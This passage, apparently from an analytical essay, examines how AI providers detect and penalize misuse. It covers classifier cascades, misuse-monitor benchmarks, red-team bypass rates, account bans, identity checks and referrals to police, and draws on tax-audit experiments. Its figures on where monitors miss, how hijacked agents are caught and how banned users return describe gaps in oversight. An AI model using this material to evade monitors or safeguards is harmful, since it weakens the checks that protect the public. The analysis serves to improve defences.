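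|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions. The last generation added about 24% to the main model's compute. 3.5% of that is 0.8%, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure of roughly 1%.

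The cascade formula explains most of the final reduction in compute. In the two-stage cascade, each exchange used a third of a full check plus 10% of a full check, or 0.43 of a full check in total. The small first-stage classifier accounted for 77% of this because it had to read everything. Replacing it with a probe that used almost no compute left little to count beyond full checks on the 5.5% of exchanges that were escalated, so the total fell to about 0.055, one-eighth of the earlier figure. Moving from the exchange classifier to the two-stage cascade had already cut compute by a factor of 5.4. Using a newer, more efficient model as the main classifier gave a threefold reduction without any cascade.

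The evidence on how well the designs protect is weaker than the evidence on how much compute they use. One vulnerability in 198,000 queries gives a 95% interval for the true rate of about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the measured rates of all the other designs. The designs were also tested on different versions of Claude, and the cascade's testers had different questions and prizes from earlier testers. The results are consistent with the newer designs protecting better than the old one, but we can't use them to rank the newer designs against each other.

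The announcement also reports a larger drop in refusals than the paper's table shows. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% for the 2025 system to 0.05%. In the table, the last-generation system refused 0.073%, so the drop is about a third. The two intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one.

None of these numbers measures the probability of detecting a campaign. The rate of vulnerabilities measures how often a determined tester gets through, and no tester lost an account for trying. In real use, someone who needs thousands of attempts would presumably set off many flags first, and Anthropic has pointed out that it could watch for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers and investigate them. It might then be likely to notice the campaign even when the attack eventually works. But this protection works mainly against the person who discovers a method. Anyone who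 learns the method from that person may succeed within a few exchanges.

Anthropic has kept the general design. SC Media reports that Claude Fable 5's safeguards against use in cyberattacks also begin with a probe and leave the final decision to a classifier. Cybersecurity is a harder subject for guard models because attackers and defenders often ask for the same things. Anthropic trains these classifiers to sort requests into four categories, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly harmless. According to The Hacker News (2026), Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions at launch, including sessions where the block was correct. This rate is not directly comparable to the 0.05% in the table, because a session can contain many queries and Fable 5's safeguards cover more subjects. A provider has a separate p(e) for each subject, so monitoring for malware may take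 a lot of compute even if monitoring for nuclear weapons takes little.

### What OpenAI's reasoning monitor adds

OpenAI's safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute, which seems high next to Anthropic's 1%, even allowing for the difference in coverage. Part of the reason is that the compute also lets OpenAI change its rules faster, which is most valuable just after a launch. An ordinary classifier learns a rule from thousands of labeled examples, so changing the rule means collecting new labels and training again. With Safety Reasoner, OpenAI only has to revise the written policy.

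Such monitors are still only modestly accurate. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares Safety Reasoner with two related downloadable models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, and with general-purpose models. Each model judged content under several policies at once, and an answer counted only if it was right about all of them. Safety Reasoner got 52.2% right. The gpt-oss-safeguard models are general gpt-oss models trained further to apply policies, and the table shows the effect of that training.

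| Size of model | Score before the extra training | Score after it |
|---|---|---|
| 120 billion parameters | 32.5% | 46.3% |
| 20 billion parameters | 32.1% | 43.6% |

After the training, the larger model beat the smaller one by only 2.7 points. The difference in compute is smaller than the sizes suggest, because these models use only some of their parameters for each token. The training raised the scores by 13.8 and 11.5 points. Even the smaller model then did about as well as gpt-5-thinking, a much more capable general model, which scored 43.2%.

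OpenAI also concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends considering one for more complex risks. A provider might therefore start with a reasoning monitor that uses a lot of compute, collect examples labeled by the monitor and human reviewers, and then train a classifier that uses less compute to take over most of the monitoring. If OpenAI does something like this, part of the 16% is needed only until the classifier is trained.

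### Detection at a fixed false-positive rate

Guard models are hard to compare when each company uses its own test. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, ran 17 monitor configurations on the same set of about 6,200 transcripts. In some transcripts, a user pursues a harmful goal through requests that each look innocent. In others, an outsider has hijacked the AI agent and the user is the victim. The main measure is recall when the monitor flags at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

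They also give a formula for the cost of monitoring one transcript:

cost = (price per token read × tokens read) + (price per token written × samples × tokens written)

Here "samples" is the number of times the monitor repeats each judgment to average its scores. The formula shows why monitoring whole campaigns takes so much compute. If a conversation has 70 messages of equal length, a monitor that rereads the conversation so far at every message reads 1 + 2 + … + 70 = 2,485 message lengths, about 36 times as much as one that reads each message once. In practice the difference is smaller, because monitors can skip some messages and providers can store the calculations for earlier text.

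Pramod and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B, used as the monitor, caught 78% of harmful campaigns when it judged each of the agent's messages alone. It caught 94% when it judged the same messages after also reading the whole conversation.

Larger monitors also caught more. The next table shows the results for four sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, when the monitor was given the whole conversation and rated the agent's latest action.

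| Parameters | Harmful campaigns caught | Hijacked agents caught |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 78% | 46% |
| 4 billion | 90% | 73% |
| 9 billion | 93% | 88% |
| 27 billion | 95% | 99.8% |

Compute per token rises roughly in line with the number of parameters, so these results are about as close as published data come to a p(e) curve, though they cover test transcripts rather than real campaigns. Returns diminish in both columns. For harmful campaigns, detection rises by about six percentage points per billion parameters between two and four billion, and by about 0.1 points per billion between nine and 27 billion. For hijacked agents, the gains are 13 and 0.7 points per billion. The larger monitor may still be worth using against hijacking because it removes nearly all of the remaining misses.

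Longer reasoning improved detection much less. Pramod and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning before the score in four types of monitoring prompt. They measured the chance that the monitor rates a random harmful transcript as more suspicious than a random harmless one, where 50% is guessing. With Gemma, the longer reasoning used 49 to 80 times as many output tokens (for the three prompts with token counts) and raised this chance by 1.3 to 3.6 percentage points. With another Qwen model, it used 38 to 113 times as many and slightly lowered the chance for all four prompts.

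Changing the question had a larger effect than either. Some monitors rated how malicious the whole conversation looked, while others rated what the agent had just done. For hijacked agents, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 61% on the same measure when asked about the conversation and 98% when asked about the action. The two-billion-parameter version scored 81% when asked about the action, so it beat the larger model asked about the conversation.

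These results are optimistic about real traffic, because a single model wrote most of the text in the transcripts and the monitors faced no adversary who was adapting to them. A false-positive rate of 10% would also be too high for banning people when misuse is rare. At a limit of 2%, five of the six combinations of monitor and threat that Pramod and colleagues checked on Gemma had no workable setting. The best monitor raised its first flag between the first harmful act and the completion of the goal in only half of the harmful campaigns. Most of the other flags came too early, often on preparatory steps, when a reviewer would have little evidence to justify a ban.

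### When more checking makes things worse

Past some point, spending more compute on monitoring can increase errors. Kramár and colleagues built a cascade in which a probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized language model. They scored it by a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, and the best version sent Flash only about 8% of prompts. Sending more raised the error, apparently because using Flash on cases where the probe was already confident introduced more mistakes than it corrected. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger and more expensive model, did slightly worse than Flash in the same role. The margins of error are wide, so the exact share of prompts that minimizes the error is uncertain.

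In the same experiments, training one probe design 100 times from different random starting points and keeping the best result typically lowered the error by 0.003. Switching from the simplest design to the best lowered it from 0.064 to 0.025, an improvement 13 times as large. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* reports a similar result for prompts. With the model held fixed, the choice of prompt changed detection by more than a factor of three.

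In the enforcement model, extra compute moves a provider along its p(e) curve, while a better design raises the curve. Anthropic has done both. It first used 50% more compute for the exchange classifier and roughly halved the rate of vulnerabilities. Its later designs appear to have kept the rate at least that low with about one-fortieth of the compute, though the numbers are small.

Better design also costs money, including researchers' salaries, labeled examples and prizes for red teams. These costs do not rise with traffic, so a large provider can spread them over trillions of tokens, and a small one can copy what the large ones publish. Automation may reduce them further. Kramár and colleagues searched for new probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models write and improve programs, and it found one about as good as their own best. They also warn that their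 techniques do not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the guard model, so any gain they measured may shrink with use.

When monitoring detects more for the same compute, the best budget can go up or down. A provider that reaches 95% recall with 1% of its compute has little reason to spend another 20% on the same check, because few misses remain. Extra spending would probably improve detection more in a subject that no guard model covers well yet, or in linking exchanges that belong to the same campaign. The benefit of linking exchanges is harder to test, since Anthropic's red-team figures and OpenAI's accuracy scores both measure performance on each exchange or piece of content separately.

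## The penalty and what a ban costs the user

Even perfect detection deters people only if they mind the penalty. For most AI users who break the rules, the worst likely penalty is losing their account.

A user who loses an account can either do without it or get another. Doing without it costs V, the value of access, which is how much better off the user is with the account than with the next-best alternative. Getting another costs R, the replacement cost. The user will presumably choose whichever costs less, so the penalty for a ban is

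f = min(V, R)

Saved conversations and prepaid subscriptions count toward both V and R, because the user loses them either way.

If an account is worth $500 to its holder and a new one costs $50 in money, time and risk, a ban costs the user $50. It would still cost $50 if the account were worth $5,000. The provider can increase the penalty by making accounts harder to replace, but only until the replacement cost, R, reaches the account's value, V. Beyond that point the user gives up the service instead of replacing the account, so raising R further doesn't increase the penalty.

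The same comparison determines whether a ban incapacitates the user. If R is less than V, the user pays and comes back. If R is more than V, the user stays away and can do no further harm with the service.

The most a user can lose from a ban limits deterrence, as the offender's wealth does in Polinsky and Shavell's model of fines. If that wealth is less than the harm, even an enforcer that catches everyone will deter too few people. With bans, the problem also applies to rich users, since a millionaire with a free account can lose only the account.

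A permanent ban is also harder to adjust than a fine. An enforcer can set a fine below what offenders could pay, but a ban costs each user the full min(V, R), whether that is five dollars or enough to put a company out of business.

### The same ban for four users

The figures in this table are illustrative. The last column assumes that the provider detects 10% of campaigns.

| User | Value of access | Replacement cost | Penalty | Expected penalty |
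|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder of a throwaway free account | $500 | $5 | $5 | $0.50 |
| Paying professional | $3,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $100 |
| Company whose whole organization loses access | $2 million | $5 million | $2 million | $200,000 |
| State-backed group | $1 million | $2,000 | $2,000 | $200 |

If each campaign does $1,000 of harm, the ideal fine is $10,000. The company's penalty is 200 times too large, and the other three penalties are too small.

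Much of what a professional loses in a ban may be stored work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) relays unverified complaints from users who could no longer reach their saved chats, including some with $200-a-month subscriptions. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's article on the same closures, lists saved prompts, half-finished projects and client work as the real trouble for people who lost accounts. Anthropic reduces this loss by letting banned users log in to export their data, although it may restrict the export depending on the violation. This makes a wrongful ban less damaging but slightly weakens the penalty for guilty users.

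Many honest professionals would refuse to get around a ban, so R is effectively unlimited for them. A wrongful ban therefore costs them the full $3,000, while a justified ban costs an offender who is willing to come back only $1,000.

A company usually has many users on one contract, and Anthropic can put the whole organization on hold. Polinsky and Shavell argue that when an employee can't pay a fine, the enforcer should impose it on the employer, who then has a reason to supervise staff. The same reasoning supports a hold, because an employee who misuses a work account may lose little if the provider closes only that account. However, a hold also cuts off colleagues who did nothing wrong.

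A hold might also discourage the company from looking for misuse. Polinsky and Shavell cite research by Arlen on companies that avoid monitoring their employees because they would become liable for any violations they found and reported. The usual remedy is a lighter penalty for those who come forward. If the fine is $1,000 and the chance of detection is 10%, offenders expect to lose $100, so a $99 fine for those who report themselves makes reporting worthwhile and barely weakens deterrence. With the same chance of detection, if undisclosed misuse led to a 30-day hold, a company that reported it could get a hold of just under three days.

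State-backed groups are at the other extreme. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the company's ban of a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, supposedly a community of experts based in Israel. The operators had tried to disguise their Russian origins. New accounts are probably a small expense for such a group, and its staff lose nothing personally. Publicity may hurt the group more than the bans, because a supposedly independent institute loses much of its value once people know who runs it. But OpenAI thought the campaign had reached relatively small audiences, so it may not have had much influence to lose.

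### Identity checks and linked accounts

An identity check raises the replacement cost by tying the ban to a person. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks the company is introducing for a few uses. Individuals need a physical government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations must also supply their legal name, address and registration number.

Identity checks burden honest users too. Some people have no valid document at hand, or only a digital one, which Anthropic does not accept. Others may not want to give images of their ID and face to Persona, the verification company that holds them. Anthropic can view the records when it reviews an appeal, and a valid legal demand could force their disclosure. OpenAI may deactivate the accounts of users who don't complete a required check, so an honest user who refuses can lose their account just as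 an offender can.

The burden depends heavily on how many people the provider checks. Suppose a check costs each user $2 in time and trouble, and 100 of a million users are offenders. Checking everyone costs $2 million, or $20,000 per offender. If the provider checks only the 10,000 users who want a particularly dangerous capability, and 50 of the offenders are among them, the cost falls to $400 per offender checked.

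Providers can also try to recognize banned users when they return, as OpenAI does. Suppose that opening an account costs c, and that the provider closes a share d of a banned user's new accounts before they are of any use. If each attempt is independent, the user needs 1/(1 − d) attempts on average, and the replacement cost is

R = c/(1 − d)

If the provider recognizes half of a banned user's new accounts, the replacement cost doubles. It rises tenfold if the provider recognizes 90% and twentyfold at 95%. Compute that helps the provider link accounts can therefore raise the penalty as well as the probability of detection. But if an account costs $5 to replace, a tenfold increase brings the penalty to only $50.

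OpenAI's system for recognizing repeat offenders failed with a user whom the company banned in June 2025 and who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that the killer had used a second account, which the company found only after the killer's name became public. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) describes the second account as a way around the ban. O'Leary promised better detection of banned users who return.

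Stricter account linking can also affect people who only share something with an offender, such as a device or payment card. 机器之心 reports that in early November 2026 OpenAI began limiting how many paid accounts could use the same device or card. Families and small offices often share both. AI Productivity relays an unverified complaint that OpenAI banned a household's three Pro accounts at once, costing it about 660 euros in subscriptions. The household reportedly used one account for wedding planning and two for reviewing code. The complaint does not establish that account linking caused the bans, but it illustrates how a single mistake could affect a whole family.

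### Deposits, vetted access and shared bans

Providers could also require users to pay a deposit D. If an offender forfeits it along with the account, the penalty becomes min(V, R) + D, however easy the account is to replace. The provider already holds the money, so the offender can't be too poor to pay. A forfeited deposit also wastes less than a ban, because somebody receives the money.

Honest users would have to pay deposits too. To raise the penalty from $50 to the ideal $10,000, the provider would need a deposit of $9,950, which at 5% interest would cost each customer about $500 a year. With one offender per 10,000 customers, the total would be about $5 million a year for each offender, which is far too much if a campaign does $1,000 of harm. Large deposits might make sense for a small group of customers with access to capabilities that could do enormous harm. Someone other than the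 provider should receive the forfeited money, or the provider would profit from banning people.

Another approach is to reserve the most dangerous capabilities for users who have a lot to lose. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes giving the general public high-level answers on sensitive biology, without enough detail for a novice to misuse. The company planned to give vetted institutions fuller access. A laboratory that lost this access would struggle to regain it, because it would have to pass vetting again with a ban on its record. A throwaway account would be less useful to an offender because it would receive only the high-level answers.

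Vetted access seems more promising than a large deposit because it doesn't tie up anyone's money, but it favors established institutions. An independent researcher or a scientist at a small laboratory may have an equally good reason to ask and still get the weaker answer.

Providers could also raise the penalty by sharing their lists of banned users. A ban from one company costs a user only the difference in value between that company's service and the next-best one. If a professional values the first service at $3,000 and a rival's at $2,800, losing the first costs $200. If both companies enforce the ban, the loss could rise to $3,000. A mistaken ban would also do 15 times as much damage, and the user might have to appeal to a company that had never seen the original evidence.

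Sharing is easiest to justify where the harm is severe and companies largely agree on the rules. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes coordination among many organizations as necessary for combating online predators. The case for sharing is much weaker when the rule protects a provider's own business, because few people would want to lose access to every major model over a dispute about one company's terms of service.

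### Referral to the police

A provider can't imprison anyone, but it can report a user to people who can. If a ban leads to prosecution with probability q, and prosecution costs the offender J, the penalty becomes

f = min(V, R) + qJ

Suppose one ban in 100 leads to a prosecution that costs the offender $100,000. This adds $1,000 to the expected penalty, 20 times as much as a ban that costs the user $50. Even rare referrals could therefore deter more than the ban itself, if users know about them and the police can reach the offender.

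OpenAI handles most violations, including most bans for violence, without involving the police. Its staff investigate a limited number of serious cases in more depth and refer a case to the police if they find an imminent and credible risk to others. Under its 2025 policy on biological misuse, OpenAI might notify the police in "egregious cases."

The Tumbler Ridge killings raised the question of whether OpenAI had set this threshold too high. Reviewers had considered a referral when they banned the killer's first account, but did not find credible and imminent planning. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account under its revised criteria, which take into account that a dangerous user may never mention a target, a method or a time.

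*Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) describes a Wall Street Journal investigation, published on July 25, 2026, into a larger group of unreported users. According to the investigation, hundreds of people worldwide had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, and experts later judged some of the answers "deadly accurate." OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It told the Journal that most of the queries were about poisons, and that it refers such queries when it considers them credible real-world dangers.

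CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) adds that the queries surged after OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, executives had told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals could block health researchers.

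For anyone in that group who meant to poison someone, losing a chatbot account was a trivial penalty. But we don't know how many did, and some of the others may have been curious or writing fiction. Reporting the whole group would have raised the expected penalty for the dangerous users and exposed the rest to police inquiries. Reporting could also discourage people in distress from confiding in a chatbot, which might remove a chance to direct them to help.

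OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026 but gave no baseline for that figure (Rijo, 2026). ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so OpenAI probably referred about one user in a million, or fewer, that quarter. To estimate q, we would also need to know how many of the users OpenAI banned were planning serious harm, and how many referrals led to prosecution.

### Choosing between a small violation and a large one

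Giving every violation the same ban also weakens marginal deterrence, the incentive to stop at a lesser offense.

Suppose a user would gain g₁ from a spam campaign and g₂ from a fraud, which does more harm. The provider detects either with probability p and imposes penalties f₁ and f₂. If both are worth the risk, the user will choose fraud when

g₂ − g₁ > p(f₂ − f₁)

If the penalties are equal, the right side is zero, so the user chooses whichever campaign pays more. Suppose a user would gain $600 from spam and $800 from fraud, with a 10% chance of detection for each. If both carry a $5,000 penalty, the expected penalty for each is $500, and the user commits fraud. If the provider cuts the penalty for spam to $500, the expected penalty for spam falls to $50. Spam then leaves the user with $550 and fraud leaves $300, so the user switches to spam.

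The drawback of the lighter penalty is that it will lead some people to send spam who otherwise wouldn't. Someone who would gain only $100 from spam would not have risked an expected penalty of $500, but will risk $50. Polinsky and Shavell show that some reduction is still worthwhile if the fine initially makes the expected penalty for the lesser offense equal to its harm. After a small cut, new offenders add very little net harm because they gain almost as much as others lose. People who switch from the more harmful offense reduce net harm by more, because the expected penalty for that offense was below its harm and some of them were doing more damage than they gained.

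Graduated penalties are far less effective when the heaviest penalty is a $50 ban. If spam carried a penalty of only $5, the expected penalty for fraud would be just $4.50 higher than for spam, too little to offset the extra $200 a user gains from fraud. Graduated penalties therefore matter most for professionals and companies, who have enough to lose that a provider can take away only part of it for a lesser offense.

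Polinsky and Shavell point out that an enforcer can also vary the probability of detection. In their example, police put more resources into catching kidnappers who kill their victims than those who do not. A provider could similarly use more compute to look for fraud than for spam. For a professional who would lose $1,000 from a ban, detecting 50% of frauds and 10% of spam campaigns would make the expected penalty $400 higher for fraud than for spam, even if both led to the same ban. For a user who would lose $50, the difference would be only $20.

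Users who already expect a ban are harder to deter. If they believe the provider has caught them, another violation adds nothing to the penalty, however large it is, so they might rush to finish their campaign. OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately once it has established a bannable offense, but users may still have access between the first flag and the end of the review. Temporarily suspending users while reviewing the most serious flags would prevent this, though it would also interrupt innocent users.

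### Warnings and repeat offenders

Providers often impose harsher penalties for repeated violations. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* says that a warning gives users a chance to change their behavior, and that further violations can lead to restrictions or permanent deactivation.

A warning is a sensible way to treat someone who has misunderstood a rule. It also makes users more aware of the provider's monitoring, which could deter those who had underestimated the chance of detection. A provider could measure that effect by comparing how many warned users later break the rules with how many similar, unwarned users do.

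If everyone gets one warning regardless of the harm, a first fraud gets the same penalty as a first spam campaign. A person who needs only one successful campaign may never face the heavier penalty. To maintain marginal deterrence, the provider must therefore consider the seriousness of the violation as well as the user's record, and skip the warning when the harm is severe. OpenAI, for example, describes its policy on helping people commit violence as zero tolerance.

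OpenAI's approach to child sexual abuse material is less clear-cut. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026) reports that people who seek such material may get a warning or a temporary suspension, and may be permanently removed for repeated violations. That looks lenient if the only aim is to punish the worst violations most severely. But OpenAI also wants these interventions to interrupt harmful behavior and direct people to help, which an immediate ban might not do. A warning is easier to defend when the system has refused the request, because the user has not obtained anything.

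Polinsky and Shavell see no reason to punish a second violation more heavily than the first if the expected penalty already equals the harm. Anyone who still offends, whether for the first or second time, gains more than others lose. But expected penalties are usually lower than the harm, and heavier penalties for repeat violations can then help in two ways. Being caught the first time becomes worse for the offender, because it raises the penalty for being caught again, and a record of violations helps the enforcer identify people who are likely to reoffend.

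Both benefits depend on a user's record carrying over to any new account. Someone who can replace an account for $5 can abandon one that has received a warning, so the warning costs them at most $5 and their next violation looks like a first offense. A professional who has kept the same account for years would lose more by replacing it. Without reliable account linking, escalating penalties fall mainly on users who were already easier to deter.

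A provider can reduce this problem by limiting what new accounts can do and lifting the limits after a period of good behavior. An established account then takes time to replace, which raises R even for someone who pays nothing for the service. Honest new users would also have to wait, so the provider would do better to limit only the capabilities that could cause serious harm.

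## Deterrence and what audit experiments show

A penalty deters only people who think they might incur it. The actual detection probability therefore affects deterrence only as far as people learn about it.

Criminologists distinguish general from specific deterrence. General deterrence discourages people who haven't been caught, through what they hear or assume about enforcement. Specific deterrence is the effect of getting caught on an offender's later behavior. Specific deterrence comes too late when a single campaign can do serious harm, so to prevent the worst misuse, a provider has to rely on general deterrence and blocking.

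A rational user would multiply three chances to work out the risk of a penalty:

chance of a penalty = a × d × s

Here a is the chance that the enforcer checks, d is the chance that a check finds the violation and attributes it to the right person, and s is the chance that the enforcer then imposes a penalty. The product a × d is the detection probability p, and simple enforcement models set s to one. For a tax authority, a is the audit rate, usually a few percent. If a provider's guard models screen every exchange, a is already one, so extra compute can raise only d. Most of the relevant experiments changed a, but they also give some idea of what happens when d or s is low.

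### Audits and the threat of audits

The clearest evidence that people respond to a stated risk comes from Denmark. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment that the Danish tax authority ran on about 42,800 taxpayers. The authority chose half of them at random and audited every item on the returns they filed in 2007, without telling them about the study. It did not audit the other half, even when a return would normally have prompted one. The audits in the experiment used 21% of the authority's auditing resources that year. Its ordinary audit rate was 4.2%.

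A year later, the authority sent letters to some of the employees in both halves. It told a third of the employees that it would certainly audit their next return, and another third that it would audit half the people in their group. The rest got no letter. It then carried out the audits it had announced.

In the 2007 audits, detected evasion came to about 37% of self-reported income but only 0.3% of income that an employer, bank or pension fund also reported. The tax authority's computers compare the two reports, so hiding a salary has almost no chance of working. According to *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), a summary by the NBER, the US research organization that published the paper, self-reported income made up about 5% of all income but 87% of detected evasion. True evasion must be higher, because auditors miss some of it.

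Kleven and colleagues argue that most Danes comply more because they can't cheat successfully than because they are unwilling to. Social factors such as sex, marital status and church membership explained about 1% of the variation in which returns auditors corrected. Features of the return, above all whether it contained self-reported income, explained about 17%. This suggests that opportunity matters a great deal, though honesty may matter too, since church membership is a poor measure of it.

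Their model also explains why an audit rate of 4.2% can coexist with so little evasion. A taxpayer who is neither risk averse nor risk seeking stops hiding income at the point where

p(1 + θ)(1 + ε) = 1

The penalty θ is a fraction of the evaded tax, and ε is the percentage rise in the detection probability p when hidden income rises by 1%. Suppose p is 4% and θ is 50%. If ε were zero, evading another dollar of tax would cost six cents on average, so everyone should evade more. But a taxpayer who has already hidden all their self-reported income would next have to hide salary, which would raise p from very low to nearly 100%. The taxpayer stops there because ε is very large.

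For an AI provider, the counterpart would be a kind of misuse that guard models almost always catch. Users who know this would have little reason to attempt it, even if they thought other violations would go unpunished.

The audits also raised the income people reported the following year. It rose by an average of 2,554 kroner (about $490) more in the audited half than in the other half, or 45% of the amount the audits had uncovered. Nearly all of the increase was in self-reported income. Taxpayers usually heard about an audit only if the inspectors had found a possible problem, so the average includes many people who never knew they had been audited, and the effect on those who did know was presumably larger. Some of the increase may have come from learning rather than fear, since people also find out from an audit which entries they got wrong.

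The letters give a cleaner measure of general deterrence. Among employees who got no letter, 13.4% changed the partly completed return that the authority had sent them. The letters raised this share by 1.65 percentage points, and almost all the additional changes increased the tax owed. The letter that announced a 100% chance of an audit had about twice the effect of the one that announced a 50% chance, as the rational model predicts. People audited the year before hardly reacted to the letters, probably because they already expected close attention.

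The effect was small for such large threats. If the effect is proportional to the announced risk, raising the audit rate from 4% to 5% would change about two returns in 10,000. But Danish employees had little income they could hide, so a population with more opportunity to cheat might respond more strongly.

Other taxpayers' behavior fits the model less well. *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* describes an experiment in Uruguay in which the tax authority sent letters to 20,440 firms. Firms paid more after reading about audits, but not in the pattern expected if they were rationally weighing probabilities and penalties. If AI users react the same way, a provider might deter some of them just by reminding them that it monitors the service. It would then be wrong to assume that doubling a guard model's detection probability deters twice as many people.

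### Checks that rarely lead to a penalty

People may still cheat a good deal when they know they will be audited. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. A typical project cost about $8,900. In 283 villages, officials learned before construction began that government auditors would inspect the project. In the others, the chance of an audit stayed at about 4%.

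Olken measured theft separately from the audits. His engineers dug samples out of each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and his team surveyed local prices and wages. He counted the difference between what the village reported spending and what the road should have cost as missing money. Because some material always blows away or sinks into the ground, he also built four short test roads to measure how much is lost when nobody steals.

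The threat of an audit reduced missing spending on the roads from 27.7% to 19.2%. The estimate is somewhat fragile, since one analysis gives a drop of only 4.8 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. When Olken included related structures such as culverts and retaining walls, the drop was about nine points and significant in every version of the analysis. The drop was about as large in villages that the auditors visited only after construction, so the threat probably mattered more than any corrections the auditors demanded.

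Almost a fifth of the money still went missing in villages that knew the auditors were coming. The auditors reported at least one irregularity in 90% of the villages, but most findings were about procedure, such as missing receipts or purchases without proper bids. Such findings were rarely enough to prosecute anyone. In the formula, a was 100% but d and s were much lower.

Officials did have reason to fear the public meeting where auditors read out their findings. Olken estimated that only about 6% of spending went missing in audited villages where the village head faced an election within two years. This fits the idea that detection and penalties reinforce each other. A provider whose bans cost users $50 is more like the villages without an upcoming election, because the penalty is small.

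More frequent inspections achieved even less in the Indian state of Gujarat, where compliance improved only slightly. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with the environmental regulator that doubled the inspection rate at randomly chosen factories. Each factory got one guaranteed inspection in the first quarter of the year and a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, according to J-PAL, a research center that runs policy experiments. A preliminary analysis by 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programs, found that inspections rose from about two to four a year.

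The researchers explain in Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India* that the factories already had equipment that would have reduced pollution sharply, but many didn't use it. Those just above the legal limit cleaned up enough to get below it. The inspectors found no more factories at five or ten times the limit than in the comparison group, because the regulator had already been watching the worst offenders. It also reserved its penalties for them, so an average factory would have escaped punishment even with an inspection every day.

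The Indonesian result makes this less surprising. Raising the audit rate there from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by about 30%. If the effect is proportional to the percentage-point increase, raising the rate from 4% to 8% would have reduced missing spending by little more than 1%. Roads and factories are too different for a close comparison, but doubling a low rate is a small change in absolute terms. The same is true for a provider that raises its detection probability per campaign from 1% to 2%.

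Making checks more accurate worked better in Gujarat than making them more frequent. Factories there also had to submit to private auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the limit when the true figures were usually higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a reform of the auditors' incentives. The auditors became more truthful, and the factories then reduced their emissions. The reform raised d for checks that were already taking place, as a better guard model does. But an accurate flag deters nobody if the provider's staff never act on it, so at some point another reviewer may add more deterrence than another unit of compute.

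### Random checks and targeted checks

The extra inspections in Gujarat were assigned at random, which made the experiment easy to interpret but the inspections less useful. When the regulator chose which factories to inspect, it concentrated on suspected polluters. Half of the factories got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might get ten. Duflo and colleagues modeled these choices and estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate comes from a simulation based on the experiment, not from a trial in which the regulator directed the extra inspections.

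*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) examines workplace inspections by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The program concentrated on dangerous workplaces but, according to an earlier version of the paper, chose some of them at random. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a drop of 9%.

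Johnson and colleagues then used machine learning to predict how many injuries OSHA could have prevented by choosing workplaces differently. It could have prevented up to twice as many as it did by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection would reduce injuries the most, and nearly as many as that by inspecting those where it expected the most injuries. These are predictions, and employers might behave differently once they understood the new rule.

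For AI misuse, expected harm may be a poorer guide to where enforcement has the greatest effect. A state-backed group could do more damage than a professional tempted to commit fraud, but the group can carry on after a ban and the professional may not be able to. If the provider wants to deter people, closer checks on established accounts could therefore be worth more than those accounts' share of the harm suggests. To block dangerous answers, it should look where expected harm is greatest, whoever is responsible.

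A cascade is also a form of targeting, so the provider learns very little about exchanges that never look suspicious. The Danish authority could estimate evasion because it audited people at random, including many whose returns would never have been flagged. A provider can similarly send a random sample of unflagged exchanges to its best monitor or to human reviewers.

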